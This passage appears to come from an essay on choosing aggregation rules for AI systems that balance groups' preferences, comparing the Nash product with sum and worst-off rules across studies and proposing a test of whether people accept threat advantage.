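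The choice of rule may matter less in some applications than in the selected cases. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data, the rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of moral dilemmas and in 89 of 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine. Bakker and colleagues had earlier trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. They tried the product, the sum and a rule that favours the worst-off, and found little difference among them.

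The study offers some support for using the Nash product when the alternative leaves a group with almost nothing. But all three groups were the same size, so it doesn't show how much people think a minority of 30 should get against a majority of 70. Every group also had the same disagreement payoff of 1, so no group had a threat advantage.

None of these AI studies varies the disagreement payoffs. The closest work is on moral parliaments, where Rethink Priorities found that its results depended heavily on the default. A small change to the health study could test whether people accept threat advantage. In the case described earlier, the Nash product is higher when each group saves 51 dollars per visit than when one group saves 1 dollar and the other two save 101 each. If the other two groups would save 50 dollars each without an agreement, and the first group nothing, the product of the gains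 would be 51 × 1 × 1 = 51 for the equal proposal and 1 × 51 × 51 = 2,601 for the unequal one. An arbitrator using the Nash product would then choose the unequal proposal, which saves the first group only a dollar. Participants who still chose the equal proposal would be rejecting threat advantage.
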